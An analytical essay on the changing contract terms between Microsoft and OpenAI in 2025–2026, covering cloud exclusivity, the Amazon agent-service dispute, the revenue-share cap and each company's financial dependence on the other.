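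The sales chief who wrote the memo had reason to talk up demand to staff, and the memo leaked just before OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described similar demand in the February announcement, though Amazon also had an interest in doing so. He said that Amazon had many customers eager to run services based on OpenAI's models on AWS.

The February deal gave OpenAI only part of what it wanted. AWS became the only outside cloud company allowed to sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, although Frontier still ran on Azure. OpenAI and AWS also agreed to build a "stateful" service for Bedrock, which keeps track of earlier work so that an agent can continue a long task. Microsoft kept exclusive rights to the "stateless" API, where a program sends a prompt, gets an answer and the connection ends. AWS customers still couldn't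 use Bedrock just to send questions to GPT from their own software, and Microsoft disputed whether OpenAI could offer even the stateful service there.

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the end of exclusivity on 27 April 2026. GPT-5.4 was on Bedrock the next day, according to the stock research site Belcourt's summary of Amazon's earnings call. By the end of July, Bedrock was also selling GPT-5.6. Amazon (2026) reported at the time that hundreds of thousands of customers used Bedrock and that they had spent more in the second quarter than in all earlier quarters combined.

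Amazon did not report how much of that spending went to OpenAI's models, and some of it surely went to Claude. OpenAI's own figures don't show how much access to AWS helped, either. Its enterprise sales more than doubled over the year to the third quarter of 2026, but its president, Greg Brockman, said growth had slowed in the first half of the year and picked up after a new model came out in June. He also credited OpenAI's coding tools and a ChatGPT product for office work. The staggering demand that Dresser described in April evidently had not yet been enough to prevent the slowdown. Access to AWS probably helped later, but better products may have helped more.

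OpenAI also faces more direct competition on Bedrock than it did on Azure, where its models were the main attraction. David Berry, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that Microsoft can now choose the best models to offer, while OpenAI needs to have the best models to attract cloud companies.

OpenAI badly wanted permission to sell on other clouds, and only Microsoft could grant it, so Microsoft could bargain with it. Now that Microsoft has granted that permission, it can't use it to get another concession. Microsoft still earns a share of OpenAI's revenue, up to a cap, so it has some interest in OpenAI's sales going well, even when Amazon makes them.

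### What OpenAI owes its new suppliers

OpenAI still considered Microsoft a serious risk after most of these deals. In March 2026 it gave prospective investors a document that resembled a listing prospectus. Nair and Dey, citing CNBC, reported in *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO* that OpenAI described Microsoft as responsible for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". OpenAI warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, or if OpenAI failed to diversify its partners.

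OpenAI's spokesperson called this warning a standard legal risk factor, and companies do list every risk they can think of so that investors can't later complain. But OpenAI named a particular partner and described what that partner supplied, so the warning is better evidence than a general remark about suppliers. It predates the April terms, though, and by then OpenAI had signed for a lot of computing that it couldn't yet use.

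The same document listed large capital spending and reliance on computing as risks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. Those risks grow as OpenAI signs more contracts. In July 2026 The Information put OpenAI's chip and data centre commitments at more than $665 billion, as cited by Deutscher. That is about 19 years of sales at the roughly $35 billion OpenAI expects for 2026. If sales triple to $105 billion in 2027, as OpenAI forecasts, the commitments would equal a little over six years of sales.

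OpenAI isn't close to paying for this out of its own earnings. It had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Radar Digital, citing the Financial Times. The Information expects it to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, together about 70% of what it raised in March.

Large fixed payments can weaken a company in negotiations even when it has good alternatives, because they make a long dispute harder to sustain. In an invented example, OpenAI takes in 100 a month, and a dispute with Microsoft would cut that to 50. With no fixed payments, OpenAI could carry on for a long time. If it owed other suppliers 60 a month, it would lose 10 every month until the dispute ended, and would be under pressure to settle. A company that already loses money and needs investors to stay confident does face this problem.

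Even so, OpenAI is probably safer with several suppliers than it was with one. In 2023 Microsoft could have stopped all of OpenAI's work. Today Oracle or CoreWeave could do serious damage by withdrawing, but neither could shut OpenAI down, and either would lose one of its largest customers by doing so. If OpenAI paid late, they would probably rather renegotiate than cut it off.

Amazon is in a stronger position. Like Microsoft before it, Amazon is both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier, and OpenAI has promised to spend $138 billion on AWS, almost three times what Amazon invested. OpenAI can't easily move work designed for Trainium to another cloud, because only Amazon makes those chips. Amazon also has a large stake in Anthropic, which trains Claude on Trainium and could probably use much of the capacity if OpenAI left.

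## What did each rewriting of the contract give to each side?

Many of OpenAI's deals with other suppliers and investors were possible only because Microsoft gave up rights in its contract. The two companies announced new terms in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026. In February 2026 they issued a joint statement on how the existing terms applied to Amazon.

The companies have never published the contract. Microsoft (2025) disclosed the October terms in a securities filing by attaching a copy of its blog post. OpenAI's draft prospectus from June 2026 is confidential (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). US companies normally have to attach their most important contracts to a public prospectus, so more may become public if OpenAI lists its shares.

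Until then, the companies' own posts are the best guide. The table draws on Microsoft's January 2025 announcement, OpenAI's October 2025 terms, the February 2026 joint statement published by OpenAI, and OpenAI's April 2026 terms. The January entries on AGI and freedom to compete come from TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
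|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud supply | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | First refusal ends; OpenAI commits to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | No change | Azure is the "primary" cloud, and products ship there first, with an exception |
| API exclusivity | API exclusive to Azure | Exclusive until AGI, except for US national security customers | "Stateless" APIs exclusive to Azure | Ends |
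| Licence to models and products | Through 2030 | Exclusive until AGI; runs through 2032 and covers models made after AGI | No change | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Research secrets | Not listed separately | Microsoft has access until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No change | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Through 2030 | Until a panel verifies AGI, but spread over a longer period | No change; sales through other clouds count | Through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a cap, whatever the technical progress |
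| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Continue | Not listed separately | No change | End |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel verifies it | No change | Not mentioned |
| Freedom to compete | Microsoft may not use OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own | Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with others; OpenAI may develop some products with others | No change | OpenAI may sell every product on any cloud |

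### First refusal on new computing

Until January 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to use another cloud. After that, Microsoft had a right of first refusal, which is weaker. Under the usual form of this right, OpenAI would have to take an offer from Oracle, for example, to Microsoft, and could accept it only if Microsoft declined to supply the computing itself. The companies did not publish how long Microsoft had to decide or how closely it had to match the other offer.

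Saying no had cost Microsoft very little, but now it could block a rival supplier only by providing the capacity itself, which might mean spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres. Microsoft could no longer put pressure on OpenAI by leaving it short of computing. The right still had some value as a deterrent, because a supplier might hesitate to spend months planning a site if Microsoft could take the contract at the end.

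Microsoft's right of first refusal evidently didn't deter many providers. OpenAI signed its 2025 contracts with CoreWeave, Google and Oracle while the right was in force. Some of these contracts may have fallen under Microsoft's approval for OpenAI to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. For the rest, Microsoft must have chosen not to match the offer. Microsoft had therefore used the right little, if at all, by the time it gave it up in October.

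OpenAI gained much less freedom in selling its models than in buying computing, which was expensive for Microsoft to supply. The API still ran only on Azure, where the models brought in customers, and Microsoft kept its rights to use OpenAI's technology in products such as Copilot. OpenAI also made a large new commitment to Azure, but Microsoft did not disclose its size.

### The price of OpenAI's restructuring

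In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that has ordinary shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. It needed Microsoft's consent and approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It faced a year-end deadline from SoftBank, with up to $20 billion at stake.

Microsoft had no such deadline. If the talks had failed, its existing rights would have continued through 2030. This resembles the case Binmore and his colleagues described, in which the side that loses more from delay has to concede more. The companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September, while the contract terms were still unsettled, Fortune (2025) reported. They signed the final agreement on 28 October.

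Microsoft got a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, valued at $135 billion, roughly ten times the $13 billion it had committed. That valuation implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. Without OpenAI's latest funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5%. The shares replaced Microsoft's capped claim on OpenAI's profits and could keep rising in value.

OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, over a period the companies did not disclose. It no longer had to offer Microsoft new computing contracts first, but this mattered less because it had promised Microsoft so much business.

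Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032, two years longer than before. It also covered models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies have not published what those guardrails are or who decides whether they are appropriate. Microsoft lost its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware, which OpenAI had not yet released.

The companies set an earlier end date for Microsoft's access to research secrets, defined as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models and systems. That access would end when a panel verified AGI, or in 2030 at the latest. Microsoft keeps its rights to model weights (the parameters), model architecture and the code needed to run or adapt a model, all of which the definition excludes. In 2031, for example, Microsoft could still run and adjust OpenAI's newest product model on its own computers, but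 would have no right to know how OpenAI had trained it. The licence therefore protects Microsoft well against a sudden break with OpenAI but is less useful as a starting point for developing the next model.

Models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use count as research secrets too. If OpenAI kept its most capable model in-house, Microsoft's rights to that model would end by 2030, while its rights to weaker models that OpenAI sells would continue for two more years.

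Some other changes let each company do more without the other. Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with partners such as Anthropic. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models had to stay under a computing limit far above what the leading models of the time required. OpenAI could release models with freely downloadable weights if they met certain capability criteria. It could also develop products with other companies. Any API product developed this way had to run on Azure, but other products could run on any cloud, a rule that caused trouble four months later.

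In the October rewriting, OpenAI got its restructuring, which gave it access to much more capital. Microsoft got a long licence, a huge purchase commitment from OpenAI and freedom to build its own models, and mainly gave up a right it had hardly used. Judging by the published terms, this rewriting was better for Microsoft than any of the others.

### The AGI clause

The original contract gave OpenAI unusual leverage over Microsoft. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI's board could declare AGI on its own, which would put Microsoft's access to later models at risk. Microsoft could also lose that access if the technology passed a set level of profitability.

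OpenAI would have found it hard to use this power. Microsoft would almost certainly have challenged an early declaration in court, and other customers might have wondered whether OpenAI would keep its agreements with them. The threat could still affect negotiations, because even a small chance of losing access to all future models gave Microsoft a reason to make concessions to remove it.

In October OpenAI accepted that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The companies have not published the contract's definition of AGI or said who chooses the panel. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models no longer depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, since the licence now covered models made after that point.

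OpenAI still had a strong financial reason to seek a declaration, because verification would have ended Microsoft's exclusive licence, Azure's exclusive right to the API and the revenue share. *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners* (Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo) puts Microsoft's share at 20% of OpenAI's revenue, which would be $21 billion in 2027 if OpenAI reaches its forecast of $105 billion in sales. A panel's opinion on a loosely defined technical term could therefore have moved more money in one year than Microsoft had invested in total.

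The April 2026 terms removed most of this incentive. Exclusivity ended without a declaration of AGI, and OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The main consequence listed in October that a declaration might still bring about is the end of Microsoft's access to research secrets.

Press accounts of the clause are often unreliable. Under both the original terms and the October ones, it was up to OpenAI to declare that it had reached AGI. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* wrongly says that Microsoft held this power and lost it in the April deal. The article also says the clause was removed entirely, but neither company's April post mentions AGI, so the panel may still exist for research secrets.

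### The dispute over Amazon's agent service

Azure's exclusive right to the API was the most valuable thing Microsoft had kept in October. Developers could buy access to OpenAI's main models from either company, but the models ran on Azure either way. Products other than APIs could run elsewhere, so the definition of an API determined which products had to run on Azure.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Amazon announced the Stateful Runtime Environment, an agent service for Bedrock. A stateless API has no memory between requests, as VentureBeat explained, but the new service would carry an agent's memory, tool results and permissions from one step to the next. It would also run inside the customer's AWS environment, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

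An agent handling a refund, for example, might read the complaint, look up the order, check the refund policy, ask a manager for approval and write to the customer. If each step needs one request to the model, the refund takes five requests. With a stateless API, software run by the business stores what has happened so far and sends it again with each request, while with the new service, software on AWS does this. In both cases, the model receives a prompt and returns an answer five times.

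Neither company has published its legal argument, but the terms suggest what each could say. OpenAI could argue that the customer was buying a service for running agents, which was not an API product and so could run on any cloud. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* supports this view, describing such an environment as outside the scope of Microsoft's right. Microsoft could argue that the service was a series of ordinary API requests inside a wrapper, and that Azure had to handle them all. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AWS deal may undermine Microsoft's Azure exclusivity rights*, the service would run OpenAI's models entirely on Amazon's infrastructure, without using the versions Microsoft hosted.

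The joint statement that Microsoft and OpenAI issued the same day confirmed that Azure would host any stateless requests arising from the work with Amazon, but it did not explain whether requests made inside the agent service counted as stateless. The word "stateless" was new. In January 2025 Microsoft had written that "the OpenAI API is exclusive to Azure", and the October terms referred to API exclusivity without qualification. The unpublished contract may have used the narrower word all along. If it did not, Microsoft had endorsed a description of its rights that helped OpenAI's case.

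The statement also made it harder for Microsoft to claim later that the Amazon deal broke its contract, because Microsoft had said publicly that such collaborations were "always contemplated" under the agreements.

There was a second problem with Frontier, the agent platform that Amazon would sell. According to the joint statement, Frontier would continue to run on Azure. But OpenAI wrote in its announcement with Amazon the same day that Amazon's Trainium chips would support demand for Frontier. Both could be true if the platform ran on Azure and some of the agents' work ran on AWS, but Microsoft had reason to ask where the models would run.

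The threat of legal action became public on 18 March in a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026) relayed it the next day. Microsoft's executives reportedly believed that OpenAI's approach was not workable and broke the spirit of the agreement, if not the letter. Someone close to Microsoft warned that the company would go to court over any breach. (The $50 billion in the headline is Amazon's investment in OpenAI. The cloud contract was a separate commitment of $100 billion.)

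Microsoft never confirmed that it was considering a lawsuit. Its spokesperson told Reuters only that the company was confident OpenAI understood its legal obligation on stateless APIs. The same Financial Times report described talks to resolve the dispute before Frontier's launch on AWS. A source close to one side of a negotiation may well exaggerate how ready that side is to sue, since a threat is useful only if the other side hears and believes it. The report is good evidence that Microsoft wanted OpenAI and Amazon to worry about a lawsuit, but weaker evidence that it had decided to sue.

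A lawsuit could have hurt OpenAI, because a court might have stopped the agent service for months while it considered the case, and $35 billion of Amazon's investment was tied to its product agreement with OpenAI. But a lawsuit would have hurt Microsoft too. With a stake of about 27%, Microsoft would have lost up to $2.7 billion for every $10 billion the dispute took off OpenAI's value. If Microsoft had lost the case, OpenAI would have been free to sell agents on AWS without giving Microsoft anything in return.

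The Information reported in *How Nadella and Altman Averted a Legal War Over AWS* that the two men held a series of meetings. On 27 April the companies announced that OpenAI could serve all its products on any cloud. It no longer mattered whether the agent service was stateful or stateless, and Microsoft never had to test its interpretation of the contract in court. Amazon's customers got the agent service and direct access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had not claimed the right to sell there in February.

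### The April trades

Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). The companies have not disclosed the rate or the amount, so outsiders cannot work out how well the savings compensated Microsoft for losing exclusivity.

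The licence became non-exclusive, so OpenAI can now license the same technology to others, but Microsoft can still use and sell OpenAI's models through 2032. This changes little for Copilot, because Microsoft needs access to the models there, not exclusive access. Azure lost more, because its sales staff could no longer tell customers that no other large cloud offered the main GPT models.

Azure also remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and new products ship there first "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, OpenAI can launch elsewhere first only if both conditions hold. Foley paraphrases the exception as applying if Microsoft is unable or unwilling, which makes more sense, but only the contract would show which reading is right. The companies did not publish how long Azure's head start lasts. GPT-5.4 reached Bedrock the day after the announcement,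 but it had already been on Azure for some time.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are the largest part of the deal that outsiders can estimate. They continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap. The Information put the cap at $38 billion, a figure Reuters could not verify (*OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*, 2026). At 20%, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of sales. If the cap counts payments from the start of 2026, OpenAI's expected sales of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027 would bring its total payments to $28 billion by the end of 2027, and it would reach the cap during 2028. PitchBook also expects OpenAI to reach the cap around 2028 (*An Eye on OpenAI*, 2026).

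Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* reports that the cap will save OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030. This implies that OpenAI would have paid $135 billion without a cap ($38 billion plus $97 billion), which at a 20% revenue share would require $675 billion of sales over the period. That is a very optimistic forecast for a company with about $35 billion of sales in 2026. The saving shrinks quickly if OpenAI grows more slowly.

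| OpenAI's total sales, 2026 to 2030 | 20% share without a cap | Share with the reported cap | Microsoft gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion | $0 |
| $190 billion | $38 billion | $38 billion | $0 |
| $400 billion | $80 billion | $38 billion | $42 billion |
| $675 billion | $135 billion | $38 billion | $97 billion |

The April deal gave Microsoft some protection in return, because under the October terms a panel could have ended the revenue share early by verifying AGI. If OpenAI's most optimistic sales forecast was right, Microsoft would have received $28 billion under the October terms if the panel verified AGI at the end of 2027, and $135 billion if it didn't verify AGI before 2030. If everyone expected one of these two outcomes, the $38 billion Microsoft would receive either way under the April deal was better on average only if the chance of verification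 was above about 91% (0.91 × 28 + 0.09 × 135 ≈ 38). Microsoft is unlikely to have been so sure, so either it expected much lower sales or it accepted the cap for other reasons.

OpenAI had wanted to pay less for some time. Muppidi and colleagues reported that during the 2025 negotiations, OpenAI told some shareholders that Microsoft's percentage would fall considerably in the coming years. The published October terms contain no such reduction, and the April terms keep the percentage unchanged. The cap gives OpenAI a similar saving later if it grows fast enough.

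### Who won?

Investors initially thought Microsoft had lost. The Next Web reported that Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the day of the April announcement, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly. Investors reasoned that Azure had been the only large cloud offering OpenAI's most capable models, and that this exclusivity had attracted business customers. A one-day price change also reflects other news, but it at least shows that investors did not think the end of Microsoft's own payments fully compensated for losing that exclusivity.

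OpenAI has a strong claim to have won. It got access to Amazon's customers, removed the threat of a lawsuit and capped its largest payment to a partner. PitchBook calculates that without the cap, OpenAI cannot generate enough cash to cover its spending before its infrastructure bills peak. If that's right, the cap was worth more to OpenAI than the money it saved, because it also made the company easier to sell to investors.

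The case for the deal from Microsoft's side depends on what it would have had without one. Its exclusive rights would have lasted only until AGI, and OpenAI had already found a plausible way around them with the agent service. Selling those rights in April may have brought in more than defending them in court. Microsoft also earns money from the sales it had been blocking. Revenue from other clouds counts towards its share until OpenAI reaches the cap, and after that its stake still gains if OpenAI does well. If the cap saves OpenAI $97 billion, Microsoft would indirectly get back about $26 billion of it through its 27% stake, before taxes and dilution.

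Which company did better financially depends heavily on OpenAI's growth. If OpenAI falls far short of its forecasts, Microsoft will have given up no revenue share, stopped making its own payments and kept its licence. If OpenAI meets its forecasts, Microsoft will have given up tens of billions of dollars, though its shares in OpenAI would probably be worth far more than they are now.

OpenAI gained more bargaining leverage, whether or not the forecasts prove correct. In early 2025 it needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, to buy computing freely and to sell its API on another cloud. By May 2026 it no longer needed permission for any of these, and Microsoft had already received something in return for each. The companies will probably have to negotiate again before the licence ends in 2032. Under the published terms, OpenAI's payments stop in 2030, so for the last two years Microsoft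 could use OpenAI's models without either company paying the other a share of its revenue.

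## How much does each company still depend on the other?

How much either company can demand in their next negotiation depends on how much it would lose from a break now. Microsoft's securities filings show its side fairly well. OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts, so its side has to be estimated.

### What Microsoft earns from OpenAI

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026 (July 2025 to June 2026), about 7% of its $331.8 billion total. The $24.1 billion includes what OpenAI pays for services, mainly computing, and the share of OpenAI's sales that it pays Microsoft.

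Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is growing quickly. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. That is up from a quarterly average of $6 billion in fiscal 2026. OpenAI now brings in more than either Xbox or search and advertising. No customer accounted for more than 10% of Microsoft's revenue in any of its last three fiscal years, but OpenAI will in fiscal 2027 if it keeps up this pace.

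| Measure | Amount | Share of Microsoft's total |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from OpenAI, fiscal 2026 | $24.1 billion | 7% of revenue |
| Revenue from OpenAI, quarter to September 2026 | $10 billion | 11% of revenue |
| Owed by OpenAI at the end of June 2026 | $6.0 billion | – |
| OpenAI's part of the backlog, December 2025 | About $281 billion | 45% of backlog |
| OpenAI's part of the backlog, June 2026 (estimate) | $218 billion to $281 billion | 32% to 41% of backlog |

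The $6.0 billion that OpenAI owed Microsoft at the end of June equals three months of Microsoft's sales to it at the fiscal year's average pace, but less than two months at the following quarter's pace. Microsoft generally gives customers 30 to 60 days to pay. OpenAI may have been a little slow to pay, or its purchases may have been rising fast, so the balance is not much of a warning sign.

Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it had committed to invest in OpenAI, and it held a stake of about 25%. Six months earlier, it had paid $11.7 billion and held about 27%, according to Game Industry Library's *microsoft 10 q q3 fy2026 january 2026* (2026), a summary of a quarterly filing. The stake shrank as OpenAI sold shares to other investors.

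At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 25% stake is worth about $213 billion, almost nine times what OpenAI paid Microsoft in fiscal 2026. Hardly any of that value appears in Microsoft's accounts, because Microsoft values OpenAI by an accounting method that doesn't follow the market price. All the investments it treats this way were on its books at a combined $12.0 billion in June. If OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft would report a fairly small loss on the shares, but its shareholders would lose a stake worth far more.

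### OpenAI's part of the backlog

Microsoft's commercial backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted to pay but Microsoft has not yet earned, shows how much of its future business depends on OpenAI. According to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*, the backlog rose from $392 billion in September 2025 to $625 billion in December. That quarter included commitments to Azure of $250 billion from OpenAI and $30 billion from Anthropic.

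Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI made up 45% of its backlog, or about $281 billion. The other 55% had grown 28% in a year, according to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the earnings call with a summary in Chinese.

By June 2026 the backlog had reached $678 billion. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported that the backlog excluding OpenAI had grown 25% over the year, enough to estimate a rough range for OpenAI's share. The whole backlog had been $368 billion in June 2025. If none of that was OpenAI's, the rest of the backlog grew to $460 billion, leaving $218 billion, or 32%, for OpenAI. Any OpenAI contracts in the 2025 total would make its current share higher. Microsoft also said that customers other than the leading AI labs accounted for all the growth in the latest quarter. If OpenAI's part hadn't grown since December, it was at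 most $281 billion, or 41%.

Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion in September 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, almost unchanged from June. That total included a large new Azure commitment, but there is no newer figure for OpenAI's share.

OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog has fallen since December, while its share of revenue has risen. This is because OpenAI is now using computing it ordered earlier, and other customers are signing new contracts. Microsoft depends on OpenAI more for this year's sales than it did a year ago, but a little less for future sales than it did last December.

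### Where "around 70%" comes from

In August 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) brought wide attention to a much higher figure, about 70%, and credited it to a recent analysis. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* gives the same percentage next to the $24.1 billion, but no calculation. Although that headline attributes the claim to disclosures, the 70% looks like an outsider's estimate based on Microsoft's disclosure.

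If $24.1 billion is 70% of Microsoft's AI sales, the total is about $34.4 billion. The closest published figure is from April 2026, when Microsoft put its AI business at an annual rate of more than $37 billion, which would make the share 65%. But an annual rate is usually one recent quarter multiplied by four, and in a growing business the full year may come to less. For example, hypothetical quarters of $6.5 billion, $7.9 billion, $9.25 billion and $10.8 billion would total about $34.5 billion, making the share 70%. The analysts may have used another method.

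The two numbers may also not be comparable. The $24.1 billion includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments, which Microsoft may not count as part of its AI business. If those payments were $4 billion and Microsoft leaves them out, OpenAI's share would be about 58%. It is also unclear how Microsoft divides revenue from a subscription that includes both Office and Copilot.

It is fairly safe to conclude that OpenAI accounts for more than half of Microsoft's AI sales, but 70% is plausible but too precise. This share measures how much OpenAI buys and doesn't capture how much Microsoft relies on OpenAI's models. For example, when a law firm pays for Copilot, which runs on GPT, the money counts as coming from the law firm. AI sales of about $34 billion would be only a tenth of Microsoft's revenue. On the July call, Microsoft pointed out that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue came from customers other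 than the leading AI labs.

Newsquawk also points to the circular spending that FTC staff described, in which Microsoft's investment comes back to it as sales. Such spending now accounts for little of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI. Microsoft paid in only about $0.2 billion of its $13 billion commitment in the first half of 2026. It probably invested more in total, because it also joined OpenAI's March funding round, but other investors supplied at least 90% of that round. Most of the money OpenAI now spends on Azure comes from its customers and other investors, so Microsoft's sales depend partly on whether those investors keep funding OpenAI.

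### How much OpenAI relies on Azure

OpenAI has not published how much of its computing runs on Azure, but its payments to Microsoft allow a rough estimate. OpenAI expects about $35 billion of sales in 2026, an average of $8.75 billion a quarter, and it reportedly lost $13.5 billion from operations in the third quarter. If its sales that quarter were average, its costs were about $22 billion, and the $10 billion that Microsoft received would be about 45% of those costs.

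About $1.75 billion of that would be revenue share, at the reported rate of 20%. This leaves roughly $8.25 billion for Azure. Azure supplied about 56% of OpenAI's computing if computing made up two-thirds of OpenAI's costs, and about 46% if it made up four-fifths. So Azure probably still provides around half of OpenAI's computing. The estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points or more, because OpenAI's sales may have been above average that quarter and the two companies may record the same purchase at different times.

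OpenAI has announced contracts worth about $460 billion with CoreWeave, Oracle and Amazon, and $250 billion with Microsoft, so Azure's share of the combined total is about 35%. The contracts cover different periods, and some of the money is already spent, but they suggest that OpenAI plans to rely less on Azure as its other suppliers finish their data centres.

OpenAI has promised to spend $250 billion with Microsoft, but nothing in the published terms reserves particular work for Azure. OpenAI could train its next model at Oracle's data centres, run ChatGPT partly on Amazon's and still meet the commitment, as long as it bought enough from Microsoft in total. The companies have not published the deadline, any yearly minimum or the penalty for falling short. In October 2026, 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still described them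 as planned purchases.

OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft seems to be binding. Microsoft can include only contracted revenue in its backlog, and the backlog rose by $233 billion in the quarter when OpenAI signed. But Microsoft says in its annual report that estimating the backlog involves judging whether customers might renegotiate. At $8.25 billion a quarter, OpenAI would take about seven and a half years to spend the $250 billion.

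OpenAI could move some work away from Azure quickly. Its models already run on Amazon's cloud, so sending more users' requests there mostly depends on having enough chips. Moving everything before 2028 looks very difficult, because OpenAI would have to replace about $33 billion of computing a year. Its Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year, but most of that capacity arrives in 2027 or later, and OpenAI already has plans for it.

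Moving existing work would also be expensive because OpenAI has promised to buy $250 billion of services from Azure. If it shifted $10 billion of work to another cloud, it would pay that cloud $10 billion and still owe Microsoft the same amount. OpenAI can avoid paying twice only if its needs grow. If they double, it can place all the new work elsewhere and still use everything it has promised to buy from Azure.

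### A safer buyer and a more exposed seller

Microsoft now depends less on OpenAI as a supplier of AI models but more on it as a customer for computing. It can use Claude or its own models for much of its work, and its licence to OpenAI's technology lasts through 2032. But it earns more from OpenAI each quarter, and OpenAI, which is losing money, accounts for at least 32% of its backlog.

Microsoft's wider choice of models protects it from OpenAI but gives it little leverage over OpenAI. Microsoft's payments to OpenAI ended in April 2026, so judging by the published terms, OpenAI would no longer lose much income if Copilot stopped using GPT, as it would have before. It would lose some prestige and perhaps some feedback on how office workers use its models.

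Microsoft can do OpenAI much more harm as a seller, because OpenAI can't run ChatGPT without computers. But Microsoft also has the most revenue at risk in that role. Whether it could afford to use that power depends mainly on whether it could find other customers for the same computers.

### Who has the upper hand when computing is scarce?

Large customers usually have power over their suppliers. A factory that sells 45% of its output to one supermarket chain will accept a low price to keep the contract. But the chain has much less leverage if every other chain is waiting to buy whatever the factory can make.

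Customers have been waiting for Azure capacity for some time. Hood, the chief financial officer, told investors in July 2026 that demand exceeded supply "in a relatively extreme moment". When engineers freed up capacity during the quarter, Microsoft sold it almost immediately. In October 2025, Hood said Microsoft gave its own products, such as Copilot and GitHub, priority for scarce computing, according to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Azure's outside customers felt most of the shortage.

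On the same call, an analyst asked about reports that rivals had won very large contracts. Nadella replied that Microsoft was selective about demand that was too concentrated or not profitable enough. When Microsoft turns business down, he said, "the day after, I feel better", as quoted in CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. He would probably have said this even if Microsoft had wanted the contracts it lost to Oracle, but it fits Microsoft's decision in 2025 to leave most of OpenAI's new contracts to other clouds.

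Suppose OpenAI stopped buying $8.25 billion of Azure services a quarter. If Microsoft could resell 80% of that computing at the same price, it would lose $1.65 billion a quarter, less than 2% of its revenue. If it could resell only 30%, it would lose almost $5.8 billion. The resale percentages are hypothetical, but the first case is closer to the market Hood described.

Microsoft might struggle to find another use for chips it had set aside for OpenAI, because a very large group of connected chips built to train one lab's models suits only a few other customers. Nadella counters that Microsoft builds its data centres so that many kinds of customer can use them, and Microsoft could also use the chips to train its own models. Existing contracts also limit Microsoft's power, since it can't simply take back computing that OpenAI has already paid for. Scarcity helps Microsoft most when OpenAI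 wants something new, such as extra chips before a launch. Microsoft warns in its annual report that shortages may lead it to change how it allocates capacity and what it charges.

The table uses the estimates above to compare what each company would lose from a complete break in a tight market and in a weak one.

| At risk | If computing is scarce | If demand has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure sales to OpenAI, about $33 billion a year | Microsoft resells most of the capacity | Much of the capacity stands idle |
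| Microsoft's stake, about $213 billion at the March price | Falls a lot, because OpenAI can't replace Azure | Already worth less, and a break does less further damage |
| OpenAI's computing, perhaps half of it from Azure | OpenAI has to cut back its products or research for a year or more | Other clouds compete to replace it, perhaps at lower prices |
| OpenAI's income from Microsoft's use of its models | Little to lose | Little to lose |

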